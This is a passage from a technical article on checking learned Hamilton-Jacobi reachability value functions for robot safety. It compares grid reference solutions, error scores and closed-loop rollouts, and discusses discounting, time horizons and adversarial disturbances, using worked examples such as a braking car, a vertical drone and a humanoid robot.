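Researchers can test a reference solution without knowing the right answer by solving the problem again with half the grid spacing and measuring how far the edge moves. For the car, reducing the spacing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s moves the edge from 11 m to 10.5 m. If each halving of the spacing halves the error, about 0.5 m of error remains and the true edge is near 10 m. A 0.3 m disagreement between a network and the finer grid would then not be evidence against the network.

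This test is quick with two variables but hardly practical with six, so the largest reference solutions are the hardest to check for accuracy. Halving the spacing along six axes requires 64 times as many grid points and twice as many time steps, or 128 times as much computation. The six-dimensional problem that took Bui and colleagues about 24 hours with 25 points per axis would take about four months with 50.

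Another test uses a standard problem with a known answer, the *Dubins car*, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. At 1 m/s and a turning rate of at most 1 radian per second, its tightest circle has a radius of 1 m. If it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, it just misses when the centre of its turning circle is 1.5 m from the obstacle's centre, the sum of the two radii. By Pythagoras, it must therefore start turning at least √(1.5² − 1²) = 1.12 m from the obstacle's centre, or 0.62 m from its edge. A grid solver should give the same distance for this heading. This checks only one heading, but it would reveal a wrong sign, a wrong unit or a grid that is much too coarse.

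### When the two sides solve different problems

Even a perfect reference can make a network look worse or better than it is, most often because of discounting. If a network perfectly learns the car's discounted value for γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, it puts the edge at 9.3 m. Compared with an undiscounted grid, it then appears to be 0.7 m off. That 0.7 m correctly describes the danger to the car, but further training would not reduce it. Comparing the network with a discounted reference as well would separate training error from the bias caused by discounting. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues' discount as an ad hoc addition.

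The time horizons can also differ, because programs like helperOC need a finite horizon, whereas most reinforcement learning methods aim at safety forever. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore ran helperOC over a long horizon for their Dubins car, and report that the edge of the safe set stopped moving early in the run. This is the right check, because a two-second horizon is long enough for the braking car at 10 m/s but too short at 20 m/s, where the car needs four seconds to stop.

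The two results can also differ because the methods allow different controls. Learning methods often choose from a short list of controls and hold each one for a fixed time, while a grid solver can choose any control in the range at every moment. If the list for the car contains braking at 0, 2 and 4 m/s², the network will correctly learn that the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, but the grid solver will still give 10 m. The difference is much smaller when the list includes the extremes, because for many robots the best control is always at one of the limits. El-Hajj and colleagues hold each control for 0.1 seconds but evaluate the margin every 0.01 seconds, so that a brief collision within the interval still counts.

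Two value functions can also use different margins. El-Hajj and colleagues squash the margin into the range from −1 to 1, and *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides it by the largest margin seen so far in training. Neither change affects which states are safe, but the values are no longer in metres, so they can be compared point by point only with a reference that uses the same margin.

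The grid solver sometimes supplies the training data too. Derajić trains networks on values from a grid solver in four of the five methods in his dissertation, so that the networks can predict the value for new surroundings in real time. Comparing such a network with more solutions from the same solver measures how well it generalises to new obstacles, but does not detect the solver's errors. If every training grid misplaces the edge at 10.5 m, the network learns 10.5 m and still matches the solver perfectly. Comparing it with a finer grid, an exact solution or simulated runs would reveal the error.

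Derajić's networks learn only the difference ℓ − V*, which is never negative, and subtract it from the known margin ℓ. By construction, even a badly trained network of this type cannot label a state inside a known obstacle as safe, though it can still underestimate the braking distance.

### What each score can miss

The simplest score is the *mean squared error*, the average of (Vθ(x) − V(x))² over many test states, where V is the reference. *Intersection over union* (IoU) compares the two safe sets. It is the number of test states that both functions classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one classifies as safe, so 1 means perfect agreement. The false-safe rate below is the fraction of states classified as safe by the network that are unsafe according to the reference.

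The table applies these scores to three made-up functions for the braking car, tested on positions from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s:

| Learned function | Mean squared error | IoU | False-safe rate (of predicted-safe states) | Safety filter at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* − 1 everywhere | 1 m² | 0.979 | 0% | stops the car 1 m short of the wall |
| V*, except V = p between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s | 1 m² | 0.998 | 0.21% | never brakes, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s |
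| V*/2 everywhere | 180 m² | 1 | 0% | stops the car right at the wall |

The mean squared error is the same for the first two functions and much higher for V*/2, even though V*/2 has the correct sign everywhere. IoU is higher for the dangerous function than for the harmless one, because the faulty band covers only 1% of the speeds. The false-safe rate also looks small, although a car driving at a steady 10 m/s is always in the band.

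These scores also depend on the test region. If the road is 600 m long instead of 60 m, the IoU of V* − 1 rises from 0.979 to 0.998, because the longer road adds many distant states that are easy to classify. IoU values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same robot.

Measuring the distance between the two edges avoids much of this problem. Lee and colleagues cut the state space into 100 two-dimensional slices and draw the predicted and reference edges on each. They measure the distance from each point on either edge to the nearest point on the other, and take the 95th percentile of these distances so that a few stray points do not determine the result. They then average this value over the ten worst slices. They also count the slices where the predicted edge has the wrong number of curves or none, because the distance alone does not reveal a missing piece.

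The faulty band in the table would stand out in this test because its sides are long, however narrow it is. Making the band ten times narrower raises the IoU to 0.9998 but hardly changes the distance between the edges. However, the distance does not show whether the predicted edge is on the safe or the dangerous side, and the percentile can hide a short bulge. The distance also depends on the units when a slice has position on one axis and speed on the other.

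None of these scores measures the gradient, which the filter uses to decide how to steer or brake. Adding a ripple of 0.05 × sin(100v) to V* changes the value by at most 5 cm and gives a mean squared error of 0.00125 m². But near 10 m/s, where the slope with respect to speed should be about −2, the ripple makes it swing between about −7 and +3. Wherever the slope is positive, the value rises with speed, so the filter releases the brakes.

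### Comparisons on small systems

Fisac and colleagues used both kinds of check in the 2019 paper that introduced the discounted update. They first compared Q-learning results with analytic and numerical solutions to confirm that the new equation gave correct safe sets. They then learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, where a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10³⁶ points. The comparison with known solutions supports the equation and its implementation, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy carries over to the large systems. Those were different problems, and for them the researchers also used policy-gradient methods, which adjust the controller directly.

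Kim and Kim used an exact formula as their reference, which removes any doubt about grid error. Their test system was the *double integrator*, a point on a line whose acceleration is the control, and it had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4. This is the braking car with a wall on either side. For a point at position x moving right with speed v, and a maximum acceleration of a, the value is

V*(x, v) = min{ 1.4 + x, 1.4 − x − v²/(2a) }

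The left term is the current distance to the left wall, and the right term is the remaining distance to the right wall after braking. V* has a kink where the two terms are equal, and its slope in v jumps there from 0 to −v/a.

Kim and Kim trained their networks only on recorded transitions, without a formula for the dynamics, and repeated this for time steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 seconds. They plotted the learned value and its rates of change, which a separate network learns, next to the exact ones. They report that the networks converged for all four time steps and captured the jumps. Checking the rates of change is useful because the filter uses them directly. However, they give only plots, without error figures, and the plots cover only the states that each function classifies as safe.

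The four runs also discounted by slightly different amounts over the same length of time. Each ended training with a discount factor of about 0.9999 per step, which over two seconds multiplies to 0.998 for steps of 0.1 seconds and 0.96 for steps of 0.005 seconds. The exact solution has no discount, so the run with the shortest steps should have had the largest bias, although still a modest one.

El-Hajj and colleagues ran two complementary comparisons. One used a double integrator that has to reach a target. Their reference was a solution of the same discounted equation, computed with a *semi-Lagrangian* scheme, which follows the motion from each grid point for a short time and interpolates the value where it ends. They report small differences across the whole state space. The test had no boundary of the reachable set to compare, because with unlimited time the system can reach the target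 from every state.

For the Dubins car, which had to avoid an obstacle, El-Hajj and colleagues compared the edge with the undiscounted helperOC solution and found that the two lined up well, although the values differed. Such a match requires accurate values near the edge, because the exact values all lie between −0.025 and 0. With their settings, the squashed margin is never below −0.025, even at the centre of the obstacle, and their discount gives every state that is safe forever a value of exactly 0. If the network's values were too high by just 0.01, the edge for a car heading straight at the obstacle would move by roughly a third of a metre, more than half of the 0.62 m it needs. The match in the plots thus suggests that the errors near the edge were very small, but El-Hajj and colleagues give no figures for this either.

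### The vertical drone

Lee and colleagues do give figures, for a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart. Its state is its height z, its vertical speed v and a thrust strength K, which stays constant during a flight. The control u lies between −1 and 1, the acceleration is Ku − 9.8 m/s², and the drone has to avoid the floor and the ceiling for 1.2 seconds. The margin is the distance to the nearer of the two. Because K is constant, a grid solver can treat each value of K as a separate two-variable problem, which makes an accurate reference practical to compute.

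If K is below 9.8, the drone cannot hover and will eventually hit the floor whatever it does. Some states are still safe for 1.2 seconds, but a reference without a time limit would classify every state as unsafe, so it would be useless for this comparison.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with the original DeepReach, with the version that Feng and colleagues train on labels from model predictive control (MPC), and with Steer2Reach, a 2026 method by Park and Tu that picks training states along simulated motions. They trained each method with several learning rates, which set how strongly each training step changes the network, and selected the run with the highest IoU:

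| Method | IoU (judged by rollouts) | False-safe rate, of predicted-safe starts (judged by rollouts) | Distance between edges (judged by the grid) | Slices with the wrong number of curves (judged by the grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepReach | 0.186 | 81.38% | 1.953 | 100% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.953 | 2.58% | 0.080 | 2% |
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 0.974 | 1.41% | 0.061 | 1% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.023 | 1% |

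To compute the IoU in this table, Lee and colleagues simulated the drone from a million random starting states, using the controller derived from each learned function. They compared the predicted safe set with the starts from which that controller avoided failure, not with the grid solution. A high IoU therefore means that the network predicts its own controller's results well, but its safe set may still differ from the true one. Suppose a flawed gradient keeps the braking car from braking above 15 m/s, and the network correctly labels as unsafe every state from which the car then crashes. Its IoU could be perfect, even though a car at 16 m/s and 30 m from the wall could stop in 25.6 m. The distance between the edges would show this error, because its reference does not depend on the learned controller.

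For the drone, both checks rank the four methods in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on a quirk of either check. The original DeepReach fails by labeling almost the whole state space safe. Its IoU of 0.186 equals 1 minus its false-safe rate, which can only happen if the network correctly labels practically all the starts that its controller keeps safe. Nearly all its errors are therefore unsafe starts labeled safe.

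By the same arithmetic, DeepReach with MPC labels misses safe starts amounting to about 1.2% of its predicted safe set, slightly less than its false-safe rate of 1.41%. Contract2Reach misses about 0.3%, several times its false-safe rate, so most of its few errors are safe starts that it labels unsafe. For the drone, Lee and colleagues switched off the rule that guards against false-safe states by taking the smaller of two estimates, so that rule doesn't explain the pattern. They did train a separate set of network weights for each of 61 time slices, with 30,000 training steps per slice.

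Small differences in the distance column call for caution because Lee and colleagues do not report the spacing of their reference grid. If the grid had 100 points between floor and ceiling, neighbouring points would be 3 cm apart, and part of a distance of 0.023 could come from the grid. The axes of the slices are height and speed, so 0.023 is also not simply 2.3 cm. The gap between 1.953 and the other three values is far too large for either effect to explain.

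Selecting the run with the highest IoU also affects the other columns. The selected Steer2Reach run is less safe than average, with a false-safe rate of 2.58% compared with 1.74% over all learning rates. For DeepReach with MPC labels, the distance between edges is 0.061 in the selected run but averages 0.096 over all learning rates. Contract2Reach varies less, with an average distance of 0.029.

Comparison with a grid solution can reveal errors that an average score hides, most clearly for the weakest drones. At K = 0.48, the drone falls almost freely, and from rest at mid-height it hits the floor after 0.57 seconds even at full thrust. To last 1.2 seconds from that height, it must start with an upward speed between about 4.3 and 5.6 m/s, because a slower drone hits the floor within that time and a faster one hits the ceiling. The safe set is therefore a thin strip. DeepReach with MPC labels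 missed this strip completely at four of the five learning rates, whereas Contract2Reach found it at all five. Missing the strip is a cautious error, since it marks safe states as unsafe, and the strip is so small that the error hardly changes an IoU averaged over all values of K. The error is visible on the K = 0.48 slice, where the grid solution shows a safe-set boundary and the network's output shows none.

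## What do closed-loop simulations measure when no numerical solution exists?

Modeling two cars that have to pass each other on a blocked road takes ten state variables, too many for a grid solver, so researchers simulate the cars from many starting states and count how many runs fail. These simulations are *closed-loop* because the controller observes the state at every step and reacts to it instead of following a fixed plan. They test the learned value and the controller together, and the failure rate also depends on where the runs start and how long they last.

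The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a region of the state space and draw starting states from it at random.
2. For each start x, record whether Vθ(x) is positive (predicted safe) or negative (predicted unsafe).
3. Run the controller from x for a fixed time and record the rollout value J(x), the smallest margin along the way.
4. Sort the starts into a two-by-two table: predicted safe or unsafe, survived or failed.

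The controller normally comes from the same training as Vθ. It may pick the control with the best learned value at each step, or it may be a second network that outputs the control directly.

### What a single run proves

V*(x) is the smallest margin under the best possible plan of control. The controls that any controller applies from x onward are one such plan, and no plan beats the best one, so without disturbances

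J(x) ≤ V*(x) for every controller.

If the run ends without failure, J(x) is positive, so V*(x) is also positive and the state is safe. This is true even if the controller is poor and the network's value is badly wrong. If the run fails, J(x) is negative, but V*(x) can have either sign.

If the network labels a state unsafe and the robot survives the rollout, the network must be wrong about V*, because Vθ(x) < 0 < J(x) ≤ V*(x). This kind of disagreement is harmless. The dangerous kind occurs when the network labels a state safe and the robot fails. A rollout can't resolve it, because either the value is wrong or the controller is too weak to save a robot that could have been saved.

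Rollouts still give an upper bound on how many sampled starts the network wrongly predicts to be safe. A state with a positive Vθ and a negative V* fails under every controller, so its rollout must fail. If 30 of 3,000 predicted-safe starts fail, at most 30 of the 3,000 are truly unsafe. Rollouts give only a lower bound on how many safe starts the network rejects. If 500 predicted-unsafe starts survive, it wrongly rejects at least 500.

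The inequality only holds if J and V* cover the same length of time, because a two-second run cannot show a crash in the third second. The program also has to check the margin often enough to catch brief collisions. For this reason, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the MPC labels, suggests simulating each step at a finer time resolution. If wind or an opponent acts on the robot, survival shows only that the controller coped with the disturbance in that run, which may not have been the worst one. The proof also applies only to the simulated robot, which may brake better than the real one.

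### Wrong value or weak controller?

The braking car described earlier, moving at 10 m/s, needs 10 m to stop if it brakes at its full 5 m/s². If its controller brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m.

| Distance to the wall | V* | J, braking at 5 m/s² | J, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | +1 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 9 m | −1 | −1 | −3.5 |

The state at 11 m is safe, but the weak controller crashes from it. If the network correctly predicts +1 m there, the test still counts a false-safe state. A prediction of −1.5 m matches the crash, although it is 2.5 m too low. From 9 m every controller crashes, so a positive prediction is wrong whichever controller the test uses.

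In a log of failed runs, a crash caused by a weak controller looks much the same as a crash from an unsafe state. The weak controller hits the wall at 3.5 m/s after starting 11 m away, and full braking hits it at 3.2 m/s after starting 9 m away. Running other controllers from the same start can help distinguish the two cases. A single success proves that the state was safe and that the first controller caused the failure. Repeated failures make it more plausible that the state is unsafe, but never prove it, because an untried manoeuvre might succeed.

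Feng and colleagues faced this problem with a quadrotor that must fly through a gate in a wall while staying within limits on its speed and rotation. Their learned controller survived from only 4.8% of random starts. They attribute this to gravity, which pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit from the vast majority of random states. To check that the controller was not to blame, they also ran two planners that search for good control sequences during the flight. One survived from 0.3% of the starts and the other, which they had tuned carefully, from 2.1%. The learned controller did best of the three, but we cannot tell from these runs how many of the remaining 95% of starts a better controller could survive.

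For two small systems, a Dubins car and a two-link robot arm, Feng and colleagues used a numerical solution to find the truly safe states and measured the share of them from which their controller succeeded. This share stayed close to the best possible except when the controller could change its action only every 0.5 seconds.

Hsu and colleagues did something similar in 2021 with two Dubins cars for which geometry gives the exact answer. They used the outcome of the rollout itself as the prediction, an idea they proposed for use on a running robot. This produced no false successes, as the inequality guarantees, but it did produce false failures, at rates of 4.8% for a car that turns quickly and 2.5% for one that turns slowly. These rates were apparently measured against the exact solution. If so, the false failures are starts from which the car could have succeeded but the learned controller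 failed, and the value network affects them only through the controls chosen using it.

### One set of runs, several error rates

Suppose a test has 10,000 starts. The network predicts that 3,000 are safe, and 30 of these fail. It predicts that 7,000 are unsafe, and 500 of these survive.

| | Survived | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted safe | 2,970 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Predicted unsafe | 500 | 6,500 | 7,000 |
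| Total | 3,470 | 6,530 | 10,000 |

Papers summarize such a table in different ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe share of predicted-safe starts | 30 / 3,000 | 1% |
| False-positive rate, as a share of failed runs | 30 / 6,530 | 0.46% |
| False-safe share of all starts | 30 / 10,000 | 0.3% |
| False-negative rate, as a share of surviving runs | 500 / 3,470 | 14.4% |
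| Overlap (IoU) of predicted-safe and surviving starts | 2,970 / 3,500 | 0.85 |

Someone who relies on the network's approval needs the 1%, since it is the chance that an approved start ends in failure. The false-positive rate is the chance that the network approved a start, given that the run fails. The overlap is only 0.85, almost entirely because the network rejected 500 starts that survived, which are cautious errors.

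Like the IoU, these rates depend on the test region, even when the network wrongly accepts the same 30 starts. If the researchers add 90,000 starts that are bound to fail, such as cars a metre from the wall at full speed, and the network correctly rejects them all, the false-positive rate falls from 0.46% to 0.03%, while the false-safe share stays at 1%. If they instead add 27,000 easy starts far from any wall, the false-safe share falls to 0.1% and the false-positive rate stays at 0.46%.

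In the quadrotor test, Feng and colleagues compared their method with DeepReach trained on MPC labels and with ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the controller against a simulated adversary. They report the false-positive rate. The last column below is calculated from the other three and is approximate because they are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Starts that survived | Starts predicted safe | False-positive rate (of failed runs) | False-safe share (of predicted-safe starts) |
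|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 0.63% | 2.06% | 1.95% | about 94% |
| ISAACS | 0% | 67.67% | 67.67% | 100% |
| Feng and colleagues | 4.82% | 3.73% | 0.14% | about 3.6% |

About 94 of every 100 starts that DeepReach approved ended in failure, even though its false-positive rate was 1.95%. The rate is low only because it is a fraction of all failed runs, and almost every run in the test fails. For the new method, the percentage of approved starts that failed is about 25 times the false-positive rate.

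A weak controller can also inflate the false-safe count. The ISAACS controller never survived, so every start its value function approved counts as false-safe, including any that a better controller could have saved. The value function is still probably far too optimistic, because it approved two thirds of the starts and no controller in the comparison survived from more than about one in twenty.

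### The Dubins cars and the Lunar Lander

Hsu and colleagues published an early version of this check for reach-avoid problems. Their two Dubins cars, with minimum turning radii of 0.6 and 0.75, had to stay inside a circle of radius 1 and reach a smaller circle at its centre. The third system was Lunar Lander, a standard reinforcement-learning game in which a spacecraft fires its left, right or main engine to reach a target area. It had too many state variables (six) to compare the learned value function with a reference solution, so the researchers relied on rollouts and on whether slices of the value function looked plausible.

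| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, fast turning | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, slow turning | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 20% | 4% |

A false success is a starting state from which the network predicts success but the learned controller fails. Hsu and colleagues do not say what they divide the number of false successes by to get a rate. It is probably the number of failed runs, because they call the rollout outcome the "condition" and the sign of the network's value the "predicted condition", and a false-success rate is normally a share of the failed runs when these terms are used.

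The choice of denominator makes a large difference for the Lunar Lander. If the 20% is a share of failed runs, the share of predicted successes that fail depends on how many starts succeed overall. It would be 5% if four fifths of all starts succeed, and 45% if only one fifth do. If the 20% is a share of predicted successes, one in five of them fails regardless of how many starts succeed overall.

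Discounting cannot explain the false successes, because it makes predictions more cautious in reach-avoid problems. They must come from errors in the network's values, from a controller that misses a possible success, or from both. For the cars, Hsu and colleagues note that the network's values did not accurately match the exact solution, which was available for comparison. The Lunar Lander results do not distinguish between the two causes.

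### A false-positive rate of 100% with 286 failures

Feng and colleagues also tested their method on the two cars mentioned at the start. The cars drive towards each other on a road that a stranded vehicle has narrowed to one lane. Each has to reach its goal within eight seconds, and one must give way early to avoid a head-on collision. The test runs started with the cars at opposite ends of the road, facing their goals and moving slowly. The researchers say all these starts are safe by construction.

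The network predicted that all 100,000 starts were safe, but 286 of the rollouts failed. The false-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts whose starts were predicted safe, so it is 100% here and would be 100% for any number of failures above zero. The failures make up 0.29% of the starts predicted safe.

The other methods in the test make the false-positive rate look stranger still:

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Starts predicted safe | False-positive rate (of failed runs) |
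|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 2.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 3.52% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Feng and colleagues | 99.71% | 100% | 100% |

DeepReach gets a perfect score because it approves nothing, although its successful runs prove that some of the rejected starts were safe. The baseline, the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues, has almost the same false-positive rate as the new method, but about 96% of the starts it approved failed. If every start is safe, the baseline's value has the correct sign almost everywhere in this test, and its controller causes nearly all the failures.

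The false-positive rate can also jump when little else changes. In a separate experiment with 20,000 starts, Feng and colleagues varied the length of the time step. With steps of 0.025 seconds, 82% of the runs succeeded and the false-positive rate was 100%, while with steps of 0.3 seconds, 79% succeeded and the false-positive rate was 0%. The network classified every start as safe with the shorter step and every start as unsafe with the longer one. The success rate barely changed because a controller can work well even if the value attached to it gives no useful warning of failure.

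Each of the 99,714 successful runs proves that its start is safe in the simulator. The claim that the other 286 starts are also safe depends on the argument that slow cars facing their goals can always get through. Feng and colleagues trained five sets of networks with different random seeds, so one could test this argument by running the other four controllers from those 286 starts.

The controller's success rate also depends on the region from which the starting states are drawn. When they are drawn at random from the whole state space, the same method's controller succeeds in only 5.32% of runs instead of 99.71%, mostly because the cars face away from their goals or are already speeding towards an obstacle. The network approves 4.99% of these states, which is reassuringly close to the success rate, but the approved states are not necessarily the ones from which the controller succeeds.

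### Tests in which nothing crashes

Some studies report outcomes without a two-by-two table. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* learns a value function of six state variables from about 4.4 million recorded transitions of a car avoiding an obstacle. In the two-dimensional slices the researchers inspected, the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grows as it should when the speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, but this does not show whether the region's boundary is in the right place.

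They then used the learned value as a penalty while training a steering controller, and compared three controllers in simulation over ten random seeds. None hit the obstacle, even the one trained without the learned value, so the test could not reveal starts that the network wrongly predicts to be safe. The controllers trained with the learned value returned to the lane and reached the target 100% and 90% of the time, depending on how the training adjusted the penalty, compared with 70% for the one trained without it. The learned value therefore helped with training, but a penalty can help even if its zero level is a metre off.

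The study also scores each run by the most dangerous learned value along it. The controllers trained with the learned value scored as safer by this measure. But two of the three controllers had learned to keep this number low, and an error in the network would affect both the training and the score. The smallest margin that actually occurred during the run, J, would have been an independent measure.

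### When the value belongs to one controller

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of weak controllers because their λ-Reachability network predicts how a given walking controller will do, not how the best possible one would. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction between the states from which a given policy never fails and those from which a safest policy never fails. If the run is long enough and involves no chance, J(x) is the correct value for the given controller rather than just a lower bound, and every disagreement is an error of the network.

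The simulated robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 joints. It had three tasks: walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and walking on flat ground while balls flew at it. It failed if its body sank below 20 cm or tilted more than 45 degrees, or, in the third task, if a ball hit it. To collect data, Chen and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, and began each episode with a random event that drove the robot towards failure. They also applied values learned in simulation to recordings they made while pushing a real G1 or throwing balls at it.

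The table gives their false-positive rate, which is the share of states followed by a failure that the network had labelled safe:

| Training method | Flat ground | Rough ground | Balls | Real robot, pushes | Real robot, balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% | 20.31% | 30.54% |
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.5 | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% | 18.77% | 48.35% |
| One-step discounted update | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% | 45.21% | 72.20% |
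| Direct training on J | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% | 19.92% | 23.21% |

In simulation, the one-step update missed about half or more of the coming failures. The discount is probably not the main reason, because λ-Reachability with λ = 0, which also looks one step ahead but has almost no discount, did about as badly. Each update carries information about a fall back by only one time step, and the simulation networks started out labelling every state strongly safe and trained for just 2,000 steps. Many of the false-safe labels may be left over from that starting point, and longer training might have removed some of them.

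In the ball task, the average error would not have revealed the one-step update's high false-positive rate. Its mean squared error was 0.18, compared with 0.13 for λ = 0.99, but its false-positive rate was 60%, compared with 6%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how early the network predicted failure. They calculated how much of the time from the start of a run to the failure remained when the network first predicted it. In simulation, this share was 98% or more for λ = 0.99 and about 22% for the one-step update. On the real robot, the share for λ = 0.99 was 81% with pushes and 74% with balls.

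A network that always predicts failure would score perfectly on both measures, because it would produce no false positives and would warn from the first moment. The mean squared error and the classification accuracy that Chen and colleagues plot during training both guard against this. But Chen and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the finished networks, which matters because a robot that stops at every false alarm is of little use.

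### Endless safety from finite runs

The humanoid's value is supposed to indicate whether the robot will *ever* fall, but each run lasts only a finite time. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode will remain safe. They acknowledge that this may not be true in practice, which can bias the labels, and that cutting off the training targets at a finite horizon can also bias the learned value.

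In an avoid problem, a run that ends too early can miss a failure but cannot add one, so J is either correct or too high. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, the braking car cannot stop in time, but it does not hit the wall during a one-second run. A test with one-second runs counts a correct crash prediction as a false alarm and a wrong prediction of safety as a success, so short runs make optimistic networks look more accurate than they are. Long recordings do not entirely remove the problem, because a state ten steps before the end can be labeled using only those ten steps.

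The braking car is out of danger once it stops, but a walking robot can still fail however long it has been walking. Extending the runs until the labels stop changing makes a later failure less likely but does not rule it out. In the narrow-passage test, the learned value and the runs both cover eight seconds, so their time horizons match, but the results do not show what the cars do afterwards.

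In reach-avoid problems the bias is reversed, as it is with discounting. Short runs make the networks look worse than they are, because a run that ends on the way to the target counts as a failure. If a lander needs 12 seconds to touch down and the simulation stops after 10, the network's correct prediction of success is counted as a false success.

Randomness also makes simulation results harder to interpret. In the simulated ball task, a new ball comes from a random position every three to five seconds, so the same state can lead to a hit in one run and not in the next. Ganai and colleagues argue that safety in such a simulator is not a yes-or-no property, and they learn the probability that a run from a given state will ever enter the failure set. If that probability is 1%, a test with one run per state will label the state safe 99% of the time. Even with 100 runs from that state, there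 is a 37% chance that none will enter the failure set.

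## Do the simulations test worst-case disturbances?

Most simulations leave disturbances out or draw them at random, whereas a worst-case value assumes an opponent that always applies the most harmful disturbance within its limits. Some researchers train a second network to play this opponent. This tests the controller only against the attacks that the network learned, and searches for better attacks have found many.

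### What a run proves when a disturbance acts

Without disturbances, a single successful run proves that its starting state is safe, because J(x) ≤ V*(x). With disturbances, V*(x) is the smallest margin under the best controller and the worst disturbance, while a run uses one particular controller π and one particular disturbance d. Its rollout value J(x; π, d) depends on both. Let W(x; π) be the controller's *worst-case margin*, the lowest rollout value that any allowed disturbance can cause. Then

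W(x; π) ≤ J(x; π, d) and W(x; π) ≤ V*(x)

The margin J from a simulated run is at least as large as the controller's worst-case margin, and so is V*, the margin the best controller can guarantee. These two inequalities don't establish whether J is larger or smaller than V*. If the robot survives a run, the controller's worst-case margin may still be negative. A failed run proves that some disturbance can make this controller fail, but a better controller might have saved the robot.

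In the example from the first section, a car brakes from 10 m/s on a slippery road. The road can reduce the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s², which lengthens its stopping distance from 10 m to as much as 12.5 m.

| Distance to the wall | V* (worst case) | Braking the controller applies | J, no disturbance | J, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | −1.5 | 5 m/s² | +1 | −1.5 |
| 13 m | +0.5 | 4 m/s² | +0.5 | −3.7 |

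At 11 m the car cannot avoid a crash in the worst case, but it stops with a metre to spare if nothing weakens the brakes. The state at 13 m is safe, but a controller that brakes too gently will still crash on a slippery road.

This also means that the number of failed rollouts is no longer an upper bound on the number of wrong approvals, as it is when there is no disturbance. A doomed state is now certain to fail only if the disturbance in the run is harmful enough, so if 30 of 3,000 approved starts fail, far more than 30 may be doomed.

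### Random disturbances cancel out

Suppose the simulator changes the car's braking by a random amount between −1 and +1 m/s², with a new draw every 0.1 seconds. The car starts 11 m from the wall and brakes fully. It makes about 20 draws before it stops, and the increases and decreases in braking largely cancel, so the stopping distance is 10 m, give or take 0.3 m. The car hits the wall in fewer than one run in a thousand, even though it would always crash in the worst case, where every draw reduces braking by 1 m/s².

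The result depends heavily on how often the simulator draws a new disturbance. With the same limits and distribution as before but one draw per run, the car crashes whenever its braking is below 4.55 m/s², which happens in 27% of runs.

Random tests usefully measure how often the robot fails under typical conditions, but they don't estimate the number of states from which failure is unavoidable under worst-case disturbances. Ganai and colleagues note that worst-case analysis can be excessively conservative and consider random dynamics a more reasonable setting.

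Their survey also shows that researchers have rarely combined large systems with adversarial disturbances. Of the 14 main works it classifies, six consider an adversary, and the largest system among those six has 10 state variables. The other eight use random disturbances, unfamiliar environments or no disturbance, and they include systems with 76 and 112 variables. The large tests by Feng and colleagues in the previous section, with a quadrotor and with two cars in a narrow passage, also had no disturbance. A single controller steered both cars, so neither acted as an opponent.

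### Training an opponent

Several later papers build on or compare themselves with a method from Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*. It trains three networks together: a controller, an adversary that chooses the disturbance, and a value network Q(x, u, d). Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a starting state and an opponent from a leaderboard of adversaries saved earlier in training. Opponents that have won more often come up more often.
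2. It simulates the controller against this opponent and stores each state, control, disturbance, next state x′ and margin ℓ(x′).
3. It moves Q(x, u, d) towards (1−γ) ℓ(x′) + γ min{ ℓ(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }, where u′ and d′ are the choices of the current controller and adversary in x′.
4. It adjusts the adversary to lower Q and, less often, the controller to raise Q.
5. From time to time it adds the current networks to the leaderboard, plays them against the saved ones and drops the weakest.

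The adversary gets more updates than the controller does, so it can adapt to each version of the controller. This approximates the rule that the disturbance moves second. The leaderboard keeps the controller from specialising against a single opponent.

The exact equation takes the minimum over all disturbances, but step 3 uses only the one the adversary picks. If a worse disturbance exists, the target is too high. Suppose the adversary has learned to weaken the car's brakes by only 0.5 m/s². The car then stops from 10 m/s in 11.1 m, so even perfect training puts the edge of the safe set at 11.1 m instead of 12.5 m. A car at 12 m is wrongly classified as safe, and a simulation with the same adversary doesn't reveal the error because the car stops with 0.9 m to spare.

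Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac point out that a poor adversary can make an unsafe state look safe, while a poor controller only makes a safety filter more cautious.

### Measuring what a learned adversary misses

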